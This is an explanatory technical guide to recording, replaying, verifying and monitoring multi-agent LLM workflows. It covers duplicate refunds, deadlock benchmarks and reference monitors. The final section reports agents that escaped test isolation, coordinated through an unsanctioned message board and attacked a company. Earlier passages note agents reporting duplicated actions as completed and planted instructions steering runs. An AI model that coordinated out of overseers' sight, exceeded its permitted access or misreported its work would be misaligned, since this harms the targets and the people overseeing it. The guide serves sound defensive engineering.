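| Operation | New model and tool calls | What the software must have stored |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a log | None | Messages and tool results, with their order and senders |
| Resuming | For the rest of the run | Each agent's state, undelivered messages, shared state and whose turn it is; the code must still be able to load them |
| Replaying | None | The code version and every outside input: model outputs, tool results, random numbers, clock readings and the order of parallel events |
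| Rerunning | For the whole run | The task, code version, instructions, tool definitions, model version and settings, and the starting state of files and databases |

### Why a rerun can differ

Developers often set a model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks each token, to 0 so that it always picks the most probable one. A hosted model's replies can still vary, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives two reasons. First, computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Second, a server processes several customers' requests together, so the calculation can depend on how many requests arrive at the same time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, which can then change the rest of the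 reply. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting.

A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed *seed*, the starting value for its random numbers, repeated its output exactly. But *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a seed doesn't guarantee this, even on a local machine. A rerun also calls the tools again, so an experimenter who wants to measure how much the agent itself varies has to freeze the data behind the tools and reset it between attempts.

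Small differences add up over a run. Suppose a run has ten decisions that could send it down another path, and each has a probability of 0.95 of coming out the same way in a rerun, independently of the others. The whole path then repeats with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Two reruns in five would diverge somewhere. With 50 such decisions, only about 8% would follow the original path.

Some decisions repeat less than 95% of the time. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents whose tool calls failed or appeared to fail. In 82% of pairs of independent runs of the same simulated situation, the agent took the same first action after a timeout. At that rate, ten decisions would all repeat only 14% of the time, though most decisions are probably easier than what to do after a timeout. Different paths can also lead to the same result. When Li repeated 868 test cases, in 96% of them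 the agent either carried out an action twice in both runs or did so in neither.

### Replaying from recorded outputs

Replay avoids this problem by never calling the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of each complete model request, including the instructions, messages, model name and tool definitions, and stores the response under that hash. During replay, the system rebuilds the same request, computes the same hash and retrieves the stored response. It stores tool results under the tool's name and a hash of its arguments.

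A program may depend on an input that nobody recorded, such as the current time. The system has a strict mode to catch this. A program that reads the clock passes in permissive mode but fails in strict mode, which also identifies the event where the program went wrong.

A request's content alone may not identify its recorded answer. If an agent asks twice whether a job has finished, the two requests may be identical but have different answers. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) therefore checks a request's position in the run as well as its content. It also requires fixed code and settings, and a record of every scheduling decision that affected the run.

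Replay lets a developer test a fix to the software around the model without calling the model again. For example, if a condition on an edge missed the word "APPROVE", the developer can correct the condition and run it on the recorded reply. But changing an agent's instructions changes the request, so no stored response matches, and the developer needs a new model call to see what the model would do.

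### How frameworks save a run

AutoGen leaves saving to the application, which calls `save_state()` on an agent or a team and can write the result to a file. In an example in Microsoft's *Managing State*, a team writes a poem about Lake Tanganyika and the application saves the team's state. After a reset, the agent can't recall the poem's last line until the application restores the saved state with `load_state()`.

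The saved state in that example contains the team's messages, each agent's message history, the turn number and the position of the next speaker. It doesn't contain the agents' instructions or the model's name, so the developer's code has to build the same team before loading the state. If someone has changed a reviewer's instructions in the meantime, the old conversation continues under the new instructions. Custom agents save an empty state unless the developer overrides the default methods.

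Microsoft Agent Framework saves a checkpoint at the end of each superstep, so if a ten-minute superstep crashes in its ninth minute, the work finished in the first minute has not been checkpointed. According to Microsoft, the checkpoint holds the executors' states, the messages waiting for the next superstep, shared state, and pending requests and responses. The application can restore it in the same workflow or load it into a new one. As in AutoGen, a custom executor has to supply its own state.

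Someone who can edit a checkpoint may be able to change what the agents do next without touching the graph or the tool permissions, for example by altering a waiting message. Microsoft tells developers to treat checkpoint storage as trusted, private infrastructure. The framework's file and database storage also uses pickle, a Python format that can run code when loaded. By default, the framework limits which types of data it will load this way.

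LangGraph lets developers choose when to save. With the `exit` setting, it saves only when the run ends or pauses, so a crash loses everything since the last save. With `async`, it saves while the next step is already running, and with `sync` it saves before the next step starts. Because a resumed node starts again from its beginning, as in the earlier $100 transfer, LangChain's *Durable execution* advises developers to put each action with an outside effect into a *task*. LangGraph can then use the task's recorded result instead of repeating the action.

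LangGraph can also branch from an earlier checkpoint. The developer changes the saved state, for example by correcting a wrong customer number, and continues on the new branch. This leaves the original history unchanged and does not undo anything the original run did in the outside world.

*Durable execution engines* such as Temporal use replay to resume interrupted workflows. As a workflow runs, its code sends commands to the Temporal service, which records them as events, as Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* illustrates. After a crash, the engine reruns the code from the beginning but takes the results of outside actions from the recorded history, as *Determinism in Temporal Workflows* describes. When it reaches the end of the history, it continues with new calls.

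For this to work, the workflow code must make the same decisions whenever it receives the same results. If a developer adds a step during a run, the code may issue a command that doesn't match the history. Temporal then raises an error, according to Bitovi's *Replay testing to avoid non determinism in Temporal workflows*. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* lets each LangGraph node run inside the workflow or as an *activity*, an outside action with its own timeout and retries. Nodes inside the workflow must be deterministic, so a node that calls a model should run as an activity.

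### A refund paid twice

All of these systems leave a gap between an outside action and the record of it. Suppose an agent owes a customer $80:

1. The software saves a checkpoint: a person has approved the refund, and the next node will pay it.
2. The node calls the payment service, which sends the customer $80.
3. The process crashes before the next checkpoint.
4. The software resumes from the saved checkpoint, starts the node again and sends another $80.

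The problem arose because the checkpoint didn't include the payment. No model made a mistake, and the approval was real. Saving more often shortens the gap between the payment and the checkpoint but can't eliminate it, because the payment service and the checkpoint storage are separate systems and the process can crash between the two writes.

One remedy is to record tool results. If the software saves "refund paid" as soon as the payment service replies, a resumed run can read that result instead of calling the service again. This prevents a second payment if the process crashes after saving the result, but not if it crashes after the money has gone out and before the reply arrives.

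The framework also has to use the saved result when it resumes. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested how five frameworks resume. LangGraph 1.2.9 didn't repeat a finished task after a planned pause, but it did after a crash, even though the task's result was already in the database. This contradicts LangGraph's documentation. The finding comes from a single-author preprint whose test code was still private in August 2026, so developers should test their own version by killing the process at different points and counting how many payments go through.

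The second remedy works even if the reply never arrives. It is the kind of identifier recommended earlier for the $100 transfer, called an *idempotency key*, which the application sends with the request:

```python
key = f"refund-{case_id}"
pay_refund(order_id, amount=80, idempotency_key=key)
```

When the resumed node sends the same key, the service returns the result of the first refund and doesn't issue another. The key must come from something that survives the crash, such as the case number. If the node generated a random key each time it started, the service would treat the second request as a new refund.

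Li measured the effect in 25,930 simulated test cases. The share of cases with a duplicate fell from 28% in the original setup, where only some services accepted keys, to 4% when every action that wasn't already safe to repeat accepted one. In tests where the first request was merely delayed, the agents retried it 432 times with its original key without causing a duplicate. They retried with a new key twice, and each time this caused a duplicate. Having software assign the key is therefore safer than leaving it to the model.

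### Why checking first may not be enough

Without keys, an agent can ask the payment service whether the refund went through before trying again. This works if the first request has either failed or finished. In Li's tests, the six strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of cases when the action had succeeded but the reply was lost. When the first request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of cases. They checked for a result, found none and sent the request again, and both requests then went through.

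Li proves that no amount of checking solves this in general. Until a late request arrives, every check gives the same result as if the request had been lost forever. An agent that would eventually resend a lost request, say after ten minutes, will therefore also resend one that would have arrived after 20. If the agent knows the longest possible delay, it can wait that long before checking. With delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting up to an hour produced exactly one of each required action in 84% of cases, and a case took almost 50 simulated minutes on average. Keys that software attached automatically achieved 94% in 1.5 minutes.

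When a service offers neither keys nor a way to check, the developer has to decide whether it is worse to repeat an action or to miss it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs each step of its durable workflows *at least once* by default, so an interrupted step runs again. For actions such as charging a payment card, it recommends *at most once*. With that setting, a crash might mean that a refund never reaches the customer, so a person has to check what happened.

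Neither a key nor a recorded result can reverse a payment, so if the agent refunded the wrong customer, the mistake remains after resuming. They also don't stop the agent from repeating a refund in a different form. After resuming, a model might split the $80 into two refunds of $40 under new case numbers, and the service would pay both. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

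### Approvals and resumed runs

Resuming a run can also carry out an approved action more than once. Khan had several processes resume the same paused LangGraph run at once, as might happen if two servers pick up the same job. In most of the tests, every process carried out the action, so approving a single refund could lead to as many payments as there were processes. A shared idempotency key would stop the extra payments, but the record would still look as if the person had approved several.

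In another of Khan's tests, a program answered one approval request with "yes", then went back to the same checkpoint and answered "no". LangGraph stored the second answer but acted on the first. A developer who returns to an earlier checkpoint to withdraw an approval should confirm that the new answer took effect.

### What a record proves

A transcript that contains "refund paid" proves only that some component wrote those words. Confirming that the money moved requires checking the payment service's own records. Li compared agents' reports with a separate ledger and found that, in 90% of the cases where an agent had duplicated an action, it reported the task as completed.

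A successful replay proves that the code produces the recorded result from the recorded inputs. *Proof of Execution* (2026) calls this internal consistency, which doesn't establish that the outside world is unchanged since the run. Replay also doesn't show that the model would give the same replies again, because the model isn't called during replay. A log must be complete and unaltered to count as evidence, but agents can exchange messages outside the channels that the software records.

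### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

Even a complete and accurate record doesn't identify the cause of a failure by itself. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can find it. The researchers, who include Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu of the original AutoGen group, call an error *decisive* if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. In symbols, let τ be the run and Z(τ) = 1 mean that it failed. If τ′ is the same run with agent *i*'s action at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to fit, the error is decisive when

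Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One. Three experts spent 84 hours in total annotating it and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements. The paper tests three methods of using GPT-4o to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. The table averages the results for hand-built and automatically generated systems, with and without the correct answer to the task.

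| Method | Correct agent (%) | Correct step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Repeatedly choose the half with the error | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| Read one step at a time until an error appears | 32.1 | 14.2 |

No method was good at naming both the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent but worse than guessing at naming the step. For the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found the right step almost 0% of the time. They were more useful when their results were combined across many failures. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of Magentic-One's failures, so a developer would know where to start.

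Part of the difficulty was that the logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not the full input each one received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that at least 21% of the failures in these logs can't be reliably explained from the outputs alone. They collected 220 new failures with complete inputs, tool logs and system settings. An agent that could search these records correctly identified the agent at fault in 65.9% of cases and the step at fault in 30.3%. Without the inputs and settings, the figures were 54% and 17%.

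Chen and colleagues also let the agent rerun the system from suspicious steps. This raised its step accuracy to 33.3%, or 73 of the 220 failures instead of 67. In these tests, the agent had the correct answer to the original task. Without it, as is common in real use, the agent found the right step in 27.6% of cases, even with reruns. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

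These percentages also depend on what counts as the cause. Suppose a writer invents a sales figure and a reviewer, whose job is to check figures, approves it. Correcting either turn would have saved the run. Zhang and colleagues would name the writer, because its error came first. Chen and colleagues would name the reviewer, because the run could still have recovered until the reviewer missed the error. A developer might improve the writer's instructions in the first case and the check in the second, and may well want to do both.

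*Who Broke the System?* (2026) points out that a model reading a log only approximates the test in the definition, since it never corrects the step to see what happens. Running the test requires the exact state before that step, so *Causal Agent Replay* first replays everything earlier faithfully. After the correction, the model has to produce new replies, which can vary from run to run. If six out of ten reruns from that point succeed without any correction, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction helped. The developer has to compare many reruns with the correction to many without it.

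### Private data in full records

The most useful records for finding a failure can also be the most harmful if they leak. A record of the refund run might include the customer's address, the complaint and a password for the payment service. *Chronicle* (2026) notes that recordings copy prompts, agent state and tool arguments, any of which may contain secrets or personal data. Its solution is to remove sensitive values before writing anything to storage, while keeping the structure that tests rely on. For example, a placeholder could replace the customer's address while the record still shows that the agent passed an address to the tool.

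This is better than cleaning up the records later, because the original values never reach the log. But software can miss a secret that a customer mentions mid-sentence, and it can remove the detail that explains a failure. If an agent sent a refund to the wrong account because two digits were swapped, blanking out both account numbers would hide the cause. In Chen and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell sharply without inputs, which suggests that heavy redaction makes failures harder to diagnose, although they removed whole inputs, not just private details.

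Redaction is also harder for checkpoints than for logs, because a resumed run needs the real account number to pay the refund. Developers can handle this by having the application delete the full checkpoint once the run has finished and nobody needs to resume it, keep a redacted transcript for debugging, and retain the idempotency key for as long as a delayed or repeated request could still arrive.

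## Checking a conversation graph and keeping a run to it

A record helps people explain a bad run afterward, but some faults are visible in the conversation graph before the first model call. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a workflow that answers email. It classifies each message, sends it to an urgent or a normal handler, drafts a reply and sends the reply. A developer adds a drafting step for normal messages but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Every normal message then stops at the draft, but urgent messages still get answers, so tests that use only urgent messages pass.

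### What software can check before a run

The tool Agentproof reads workflows from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK and translates them into the same kind of graph. It finds a missing connection by looking for a node that has no outgoing edge and isn't an exit. It then prints a path from the start to that node, so the developer can see where messages get stuck.

Software can check several properties of a graph in similar ways:

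| Property | Method | Fault it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Every node is reachable | Search forwards from the start | No edge leads to the translator |
| An exit is reachable from every node | Search backwards from the exits | Two agents form a loop with no way out |
| There are no dead ends | Look for nodes without outgoing edges | A draft never reaches the sending step |
| Message types match | Compare what one node sends with what the next accepts | The reviewer sends true or false, but the publisher expects text |
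| Nobody can skip a required step | Remove the step and search again from the start | A path to the publisher avoids the reviewer |

The second property combines two searches. If Reach(*s*) contains every node that a path from the start *s* leads to, and Back(*F*) contains every node from which a path leads to one of the exits *F*, then the graph passes when

Reach(*s*) ⊆ Back(*F*).

The earlier graph of a writer, a runner and a reviewer passes the check because all three can reach the end. As with Concordat's protocols, passing shows that a run can end but doesn't guarantee that it will.

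Checking whether a run can skip a step gives a firmer result. In the graph with a writer, a reviewer and a publisher, a search from the writer can't reach the publisher if it leaves out the reviewer. Every path from the writer to the publisher therefore passes through the reviewer, whatever the models write. In the open group chat, the same search reaches the publisher in one step.

Frameworks do some of these checks themselves. According to Microsoft, when a developer builds a workflow, Agent Framework checks that message types are compatible and that every executor is reachable from the start. The documentation doesn't list a check that the workflow can reach an exit. Compatible types also don't guarantee suitable content, since an approved draft and a rejected one are both text.

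Checks often miss faults in the conditions on edges. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) points out that graph frameworks don't check whether a developer's routing rules cover every case or contradict each other. The earlier graph, with edges only for "CONTINUE" and "STOP", would therefore pass every check in the table.

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows of their own. The tool found structural faults in five, including a brainstorming group that could never reach its exit. Ten of the 18 had no step for human approval, which is a fault only if the task needs one. The researchers had planted the faults, so these figures measure what the tool can detect rather than how common the faults are.

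The result also depends on how accurately the tool interprets the code. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would classify a node called `manager_approval` as a model call, and could presumably classify a model call named `human_style_editor` as a human step.

A developer can also write a rule that doesn't enforce what they intended. One of Agentproof's example policies is meant to ensure that software deployments get approval. As written, it requires an approval after each deployment and before the next, so an approval that arrives once the software is already live would satisfy it.

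Similar tools look for missing limits. *λ_A* (2026) describes a rule that flags a group chat that has neither a maximum number of turns or rounds nor a test for a closing message. A chat with only the closing-message test passes, though Hou and colleagues' loop analyser wouldn't count that test as a bound.

### Why no checker works for all code

It would be simpler to have a program that reads any agent's code and answers whether it will stop. No such program can exist. Suppose someone had written one, called `halts`, that always gave the right answer. Then someone else could write this:

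```python
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
```

When `contrary` runs on its own code, it loops forever if `halts` returns that it will stop, and it stops if `halts` returns that it will loop forever. Either result is wrong, so `halts` can't always be right.

This is the *halting problem*. Rice's theorem extends its undecidability to every non-trivial property of what programs do, as *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) explains. The same limit applies to an agent that can write and run arbitrary code, apart from any uncertainty about what its model will output.

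The theorem rules out any single method that gives the right answer for every program and input, but many particular programs are easy to judge. For example, a loop that makes at most ten model calls will stop if each call returns. Developers can also estimate from trial runs how often an agent fails, without proving anything about all possible runs. *SoK* (2025) therefore goes too far in concluding from the theorem that an agent's risk cannot be quantified in advance.

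The checks in the table avoid the problem because they test only whether a path exists in a graph with a finite number of nodes and edges. The checker assumes that a run could take any conditional edge, so it doesn't have to predict a model's reply or work out what a condition means. This can cause false alarms, because the path it reports may be one that the conditions never allow. Xavier and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

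Some restricted languages can guarantee that a run will end, as well as that it has a path to an end. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studied workflows in which each step has a limited number of attempts, but a later failure can send work back to a finished step. This *repair* restores the attempts of the steps it repeats. If each step has its own limit on repairs, two steps can send work back to each other forever, because each repair restores what the other has used up. No general method can decide which workflows of this kind end.

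Their solution is one repair limit for the whole run. With at most *R* repairs and *mᵢ* attempts for step *i*, a run makes no more than

(*R* + 1) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *mₙ*)

attempts. Three steps with five attempts each and two repairs for the run can therefore take at most 3 × 15 = 45 attempts. A developer can calculate this before starting, though it still assumes that each attempt ends.

### Agents that wait for each other

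A *deadlock* occurs when every agent in a group is waiting for another agent in the group, so none can continue. If we draw an edge from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for, the deadlock appears as a cycle. *SyncPlan* (2026) searches for these cycles during a run and, when it finds one, has a coordinator make a new plan.

Some deadlocks are visible before a run, like the one in the earlier GraphFlow example, where B and C could wait for each other. Others depend on how the agents behave, especially when they compete for a resource that only one can use at a time.

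*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with the dining philosophers problem, a standard computer science puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. To eat, an agent needs both the fork on its left and the one on its right. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, no fork remains, and each agent waits for a neighbour to put one down.

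On each turn, an agent could take the left or right fork, release what it held, or wait. In the base setting, the agents acted at the same time and couldn't send messages. In a second setting, they acted one after another. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in deadlock.

| Agent | Acting at the same time | Acting one after another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
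| Grok 4.1 | 70.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Random permitted actions | 13.3 | 0.0 |

Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 runs. The margin of error for GPT-5.2 runs from 11.2% to 46.9%, so the test can't distinguish it from an agent acting at random. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also counted runs as deadlocks when the agents hadn't eaten enough after 30 time steps. That explains the odd results for Claude and Grok when they acted one after another. They mostly waited too much, which isn't a circular wait.

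The researchers then changed the setting for Gemini, with these results when the agents acted at the same time:

| Change | Runs with deadlock (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0 |
| One round of discussion before each action | 86.7 |
| Three rounds | 0.0 |
| Five rounds | 5.0 |
| Memory of the last three time steps, without discussion | 85.0 |
| A rule in the prompt about which fork to take first | 0.0 |
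| Ten agents instead of five | 10.0 |

One round of discussion made no clear difference. Each agent learned what its neighbours planned, but they all had to react at the same time and probably often reacted alike. Three rounds gave them time to settle on different actions, but took four to five times as many model calls.

The rule about forks added no overhead. It told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to take the left. The agents deadlock, with all five forks taken and nobody able to eat, only if every agent holds its left fork or every agent holds its right. Agents that follow the rule start on different sides, so neither can happen. Gemini followed it well enough to avoid deadlock in all 20 runs, but the rule was only an instruction and software didn't enforce it. When two agents both want to edit the same two files, software could enforce a safer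 rule by giving an agent either both files or neither.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. Their Gemini results show that the protocol can matter a lot, but they tested most of the protocol changes only on that model. Deadlock rates under the same base protocol ranged from 25% to 90% across models, so the model seems to matter too. Newer models may do better than any of the five tested.

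### One workflow for all agents

One important type of deadlock occurs when an agent waits for a message that no other agent sends. Developers can prevent it by choosing a language in which it can't occur. If they write each agent's program separately, they have to make sure that every expected message is sent, in every branch and every order of events. ZipperGen, which Bollig, Függer and Nowak describe in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), instead derives each agent's program from a single workflow that the developer writes for all the agents.

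A workflow consists of local actions, messages, sequences, choices and loops. A local action can be a model call, a tool call or a person's decision. Each choice or loop has an *owner*, the one agent that decides which branch to take or whether to repeat the loop.

In their main example, a planner makes a plan and decides whether a human reviewer should look at it. An executor carries out the plan, and an orchestrator writes the final summary. In simplified notation, the workflow is:

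```text
planner:  plan, needs_review = make_plan(task)
if needs_review (owner: planner):
    planner -> reviewer:  plan
    reviewer:  critique = review(plan)
    reviewer -> orchestrator:  critique
else:
    planner:  record that review was skipped
planner -> executor:  plan
executor:  result = execute(plan)
executor -> orchestrator:  result
orchestrator:  summary = finalize(critique, result)
```

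Now suppose each agent simply checks its incoming messages and handles whichever arrives first, a method called *polling*. A run could go like this:

1. The planner sends the plan to the reviewer and, without waiting, to the executor.
2. The executor finishes and sends its result to the orchestrator before the reviewer has opened the plan.
3. The orchestrator takes the result first, although the workflow has the critique come first.

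The orchestrator might now write its summary as if nobody were reviewing the plan. Only the planner has access to which branch it selected, so the orchestrator can't check whether a critique is coming.

ZipperGen solves this with *control messages*, which the owner of a choice sends to every other agent that takes part in either branch. Here the planner informs the reviewer and the orchestrator. The executor doesn't need to know, because it gets the plan in both cases. The four derived programs are:

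| Agent | Program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Make the plan and choose. Tell the reviewer and the orchestrator the choice. If it is yes, send the plan to the reviewer; if no, record that. Then send the plan to the executor. |
| Reviewer | Wait for the choice. If it is yes, receive the plan, review it and send the critique to the orchestrator. |
| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the result to the orchestrator. |
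| Orchestrator | Wait for the choice. If it is yes, receive the critique. Then receive the result and write the summary. |

Each pair of agents has a separate queue for each direction. If the result arrives early, it stays in the executor's queue until the orchestrator has read the critique.

Loops need control messages for the same reason. In another workflow from Bollig and colleagues, two models assess whether a patient has a certain diagnosis, then exchange their reasons until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. At each round, the first model's agent decides whether to continue and tells the second agent, which couldn't otherwise know that the discussion was over.

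A workflow can send its messages in the correct order and still be unsafe. In the planner's example, the executor can finish the job while the reviewer is still reading, so the critique affects only the summary. For the review to stop a bad plan, the developer would have to make the executor wait for the reviewer's approval. ZipperGen would preserve that order in the derived programs, but the developer has to decide whether the workflow needs it.

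### Why the derived programs can't get stuck

Bollig and colleagues define freedom from deadlock in terms of partial runs. A set of programs *D* is deadlock-free if, for every partial run *M*, there is a complete run *M′* that begins with *M*:

∀*M* ∈ Partial(*D*) ∃*M′* ∈ Complete(*D*): *M* ≼ *M′*.

The derived programs have this property because some step can always go ahead. In any partial run, the agents involved in the first unfinished step of the workflow have completed everything before it. If that step is a message, the sender can send it and the receiver is ready for it. If it is a choice, its owner can choose and inform the others.

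The proof is difficult because the agents don't move through the workflow together. The executor may finish its part before the reviewer begins. In their "Zipper lemma", Bollig and colleagues proved that the slower agents can always complete the earlier steps in a way that fits what the faster ones have already done. They also proved that, apart from the control messages, the complete runs of the derived programs match those of the original workflow. They checked both results with Lean, software that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. Those checks cover the mathematical definitions, but not the separate Python code that follows them.

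Writing the whole exchange first and deriving each participant's part from it is an idea older than language models. In *multiparty session types*, a *global type* describes who sends what kind of message to whom, and software derives from it a local type that each participant's program must follow. *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026) describes this derivation as a partial function, which means that some global types yield no local ones. A typical obstacle is a participant who should behave differently in two branches but never learns which one was chosen. The orchestrator would have this problem without control messages. ZipperGen adds them automatically, so every valid workflow yields a program for each agent.

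*Choreographies* are even closer to ZipperGen. A choreography is one program for all participants, written as a series of exchanges such as "Alice sends Bob the price". Software then derives a separate program for each participant. HasChor, an existing choreography library, also sends participants the outcome of a condition so that they know which branch to follow.

### What the proof leaves out

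ZipperGen guarantees only that a partial run can be completed. If the reviewer never answers, the orchestrator waits forever, but the programs still count as deadlock-free because a complete run exists in which the reviewer does answer. The proof assumes that every loop ends, and it doesn't establish that model calls return. Bollig and colleagues leave the handling of calls that don't return, including timeouts, to future work.

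The proof can also miss a deadlock that happens inside actions. Suppose two agents each run a script that locks one file and then waits for the file the other has locked. ZipperGen treats each script as a single action and doesn't check what it does. The dining philosophers could still deadlock if they picked up their forks inside actions like these.

A well-formed workflow can still give the wrong answer. Bollig and colleagues asked six models to write workflows that divided a calculation among three calculators. In half of the cases, the calculation included a division by zero, and the workflow was supposed to return 0 for the whole expression. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts in each. ZipperGen accepted GPT-4.1's first attempt in all ten runs, but only six of the workflows returned the right number. The other four replaced only the division with 0 and returned −10. GPT-4o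 mini and two small local models never produced an acceptable workflow. These models are old, and newer ones may do better, but a model can still misunderstand a task and write a valid workflow for the wrong one.

Some researchers use contracts to include the content of each step in the proof. *Lean4Agent* (2026) has the developer state what each model step needs and what it should produce, then verifies that the steps fit together. For example, it can detect that a summary step needs sources no earlier step collects. But it assumes that a model step can produce the output specified in its contract when its requirements are met, which is the part most likely to fail.

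Good tests can check the actual output. Bhardwaj and colleagues require an independent check before any step counts as done, and prove that their software never accepts the worker's own claim in place of that check. In their own collection of workflows, they found 47 checks that could pass because the thing they were meant to test was missing. One check, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations in the formats on its reference list, so it never examined invented ones in other formats.

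The repaired checks let through none of 209 deliberately damaged results, but they missed a new kind of damage 23.3% of the time. The first test had mainly shown that the checks fitted the damage used to improve them.

### Monitors during a run

Some rules can only be checked during a run because they depend on what an agent has just done. A *reference monitor* is a trusted component that every relevant action must pass through and that can block actions that break a rule. *VIGIL* (2026) builds one for agents and stresses that it must be impossible to bypass.

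A monitor for the publishing example could be very short:

```python
edges = {
    ("writer", "reviewer"),
    ("reviewer", "writer"),
    ("reviewer", "publisher"),
}

def before_turn(previous, proposed):
    if (previous, proposed) not in edges:
        raise TransitionRefused(previous, proposed)
```

The software calls this function after a model picks the next speaker and before that speaker's turn begins. The model can still choose between the writer and the publisher after a review, but it can't send a draft from the writer straight to the publisher. This gives a group chat the main benefit of a graph while keeping its selector.

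Other monitors take the run's history into account, as Concordat does for tool permissions. Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), checks whether the run so far, together with each proposed tool call, would still comply with the specification. Agentproof can apply the same rules to every path in the graph before a run and to events during the run. The developer decides whether a violation during the run triggers a warning, blocks the action, halts the run or is referred to a person.

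A monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules whose violation becomes certain at some definite moment. "Nobody publishes before the reviewer has spoken" is a safety property. "The reviewer will answer eventually" isn't, because the answer could still come however long the run has waited. Adding a deadline, as in "The reviewer answers within an hour", makes it a safety property, but the monitor still can't produce the review. When the hour is up, it can only stop the run or take some other fixed action.

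A monitor's decisions also depend on the accuracy of its inputs. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a LangGraph agent responds to computer incidents. The graph offers only actions that make sense at the current stage, and the monitor decides whether one, such as a destructive repair, may run. But ordinary application code decides whether an approval is valid, so a mistake in that code would lead the monitor to permit the wrong action. The researchers ran only four examples with a small model, to illustrate the design rather than measure how well it works.

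There is little evidence that monitors with a memory do better than simple filters. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied one to two existing security benchmarks and found that the benchmarks' records largely lacked approvals, times and changes of state. With so little history, the rules could only classify actions as risky or not, and a list of keywords would have classified them the same way. A fair test needs benchmarks in which the same action can be right or wrong depending on what came before it.

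Even a perfect transition monitor leaves two gaps. A planted instruction can send a run along an edge that the graph permits, so the monitor alone doesn't provide control-flow integrity. *StateGate* (2026) also points out that a permitted transition doesn't mean the agent completed the previous step.

### Channels that the graph doesn't contain

A graph of permitted turns doesn't describe who can communicate with whom. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore separates the *control graph*, which contains the permitted handoffs, from the *message graph*, which specifies who receives each output. But agents can communicate in ways that appear in neither graph.

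This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a test of their hacking skills attacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research institute METR, found that the agents had used an unsanctioned shared message board to coordinate the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and that roughly 700 directly attacked the company.

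As a conversation graph, the intended system had about 1,200 nodes and no edges. A board that all the agents could use would connect as many as 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs. The intended graph would have passed every check in this section, because no agent could influence another, no group could deadlock, and each agent's effective tool set was its own tool list. A monitor that watched only declared messages would have had nothing to reject.

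The isolation in that incident came from the test environment, not from a framework such as AutoGen, so the incident isn't a failure of conversation graphs as such. But a developer who relies on missing edges likewise assumes that agents without an edge between them can't exchange information. The software that runs the graph can enforce that separation only for messages that pass through it.

A shared folder is enough to make the assumption false. Suppose the publisher posts everything in a folder called `ready`, and the writer's file tool can write to any folder. The writer can then save an unreviewed draft in `ready`. When the reviewer approves a different text and the publisher takes its turn, both texts go online, even though every turn followed a permitted edge.

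Developers can look for such channels by adding shared resources to the graph. Every folder, database, web service and account becomes a node, with an edge from each agent that can write to it and to each agent that can read it. In the example, the search for skipped steps now finds a path from the writer through the `ready` folder to the publisher that avoids the reviewer. The developer can close this path by letting only the reviewer's software write to that folder.

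The operating system or the network has to enforce that restriction, because an agent that can run arbitrary commands isn't limited to the framework's tools. Giving each agent its own account and storage, and allowing network access only to listed services, closes many of the channels. Others stay open because agents often need a shared service to do their work, and a service that stores data for one agent may let another read it. The developer needs to keep a log of those services outside the agents' control and monitor what passes through them as well as which agent speaks next.
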